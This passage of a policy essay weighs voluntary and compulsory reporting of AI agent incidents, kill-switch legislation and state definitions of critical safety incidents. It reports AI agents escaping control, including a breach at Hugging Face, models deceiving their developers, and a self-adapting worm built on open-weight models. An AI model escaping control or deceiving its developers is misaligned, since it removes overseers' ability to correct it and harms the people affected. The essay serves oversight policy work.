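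If the American developer refused to stop the agent, the British government could not order it to. The US government has no dedicated power to do so either. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed creating one through the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office. In most accidents, though, the developer will also want to stop the agent, and the delay will come from not knowing what the agent has done.

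### Is voluntary reporting enough?

Companies have disclosed several serious incidents even though no law clearly required them to. OpenAI published a summary of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. In August, an official at the Department of Homeland Security told Cybersecurity Dive that companies were engaging with the department's leaders more deliberately. A voluntary system can also accept reports from people who have no duty to make them. In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents and asked where else a whistleblower at an AI company could go.

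Voluntary reporting may produce franker reports, which is the best reason to keep it voluntary. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed could help someone sue the company. Under a legal duty, a company's lawyers might send only the minimum required. Arnold and Llerena favour mandatory reporting but warn that a badly designed duty can backfire. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer assessments.

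Existing American laws impose only a narrow duty to report incidents. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all those conditions. They point out that the laws require a report only if the model was deceptive, which may take an investigation to establish.

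When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses which details to share. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders still wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A group of AI leaders wrote that the incident showed how limited the government's view of frontier models was, and called for a federal investigation with independent auditors (ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident*, 2026). Other developers then searched their own records and found similar incidents that they had missed or not disclosed. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer, which would mean the public knows about only a small fraction of them.

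In the United States, cooperation is also becoming less voluntary. The Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has no statutory authority, but the Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). This pressure may produce more reports, but it doesn't give companies a clear definition of what to report or legal protection for reporting it. The task force reportedly plans to cover incident reporting in its recommendations, which are due around February 2027 (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

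A short compulsory notice would probably work better than either a purely voluntary system or a long compulsory report. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where rapid reporting would hinder efforts to stop the harm. The company would first say only that an incident had happened, then send the details once it was over. In the hospital example, a two-line notice on Monday morning would be enough to end the search for a criminal. Legal protection for the later report would encourage companies to be candid, and notices would be easier to match with victims' reports if they all went to one office. Near misses are better suited to voluntary or anonymous reporting, because they are numerous and a company can easily avoid recording them.

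A duty on developers to report incidents would still miss those caused by agents that run on open-weight models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that covers these agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) and adapt its strategy as it spreads. Developers cannot monitor downloaded models, so the first report will usually have to come from a victim, who will most likely call a cyber security agency.
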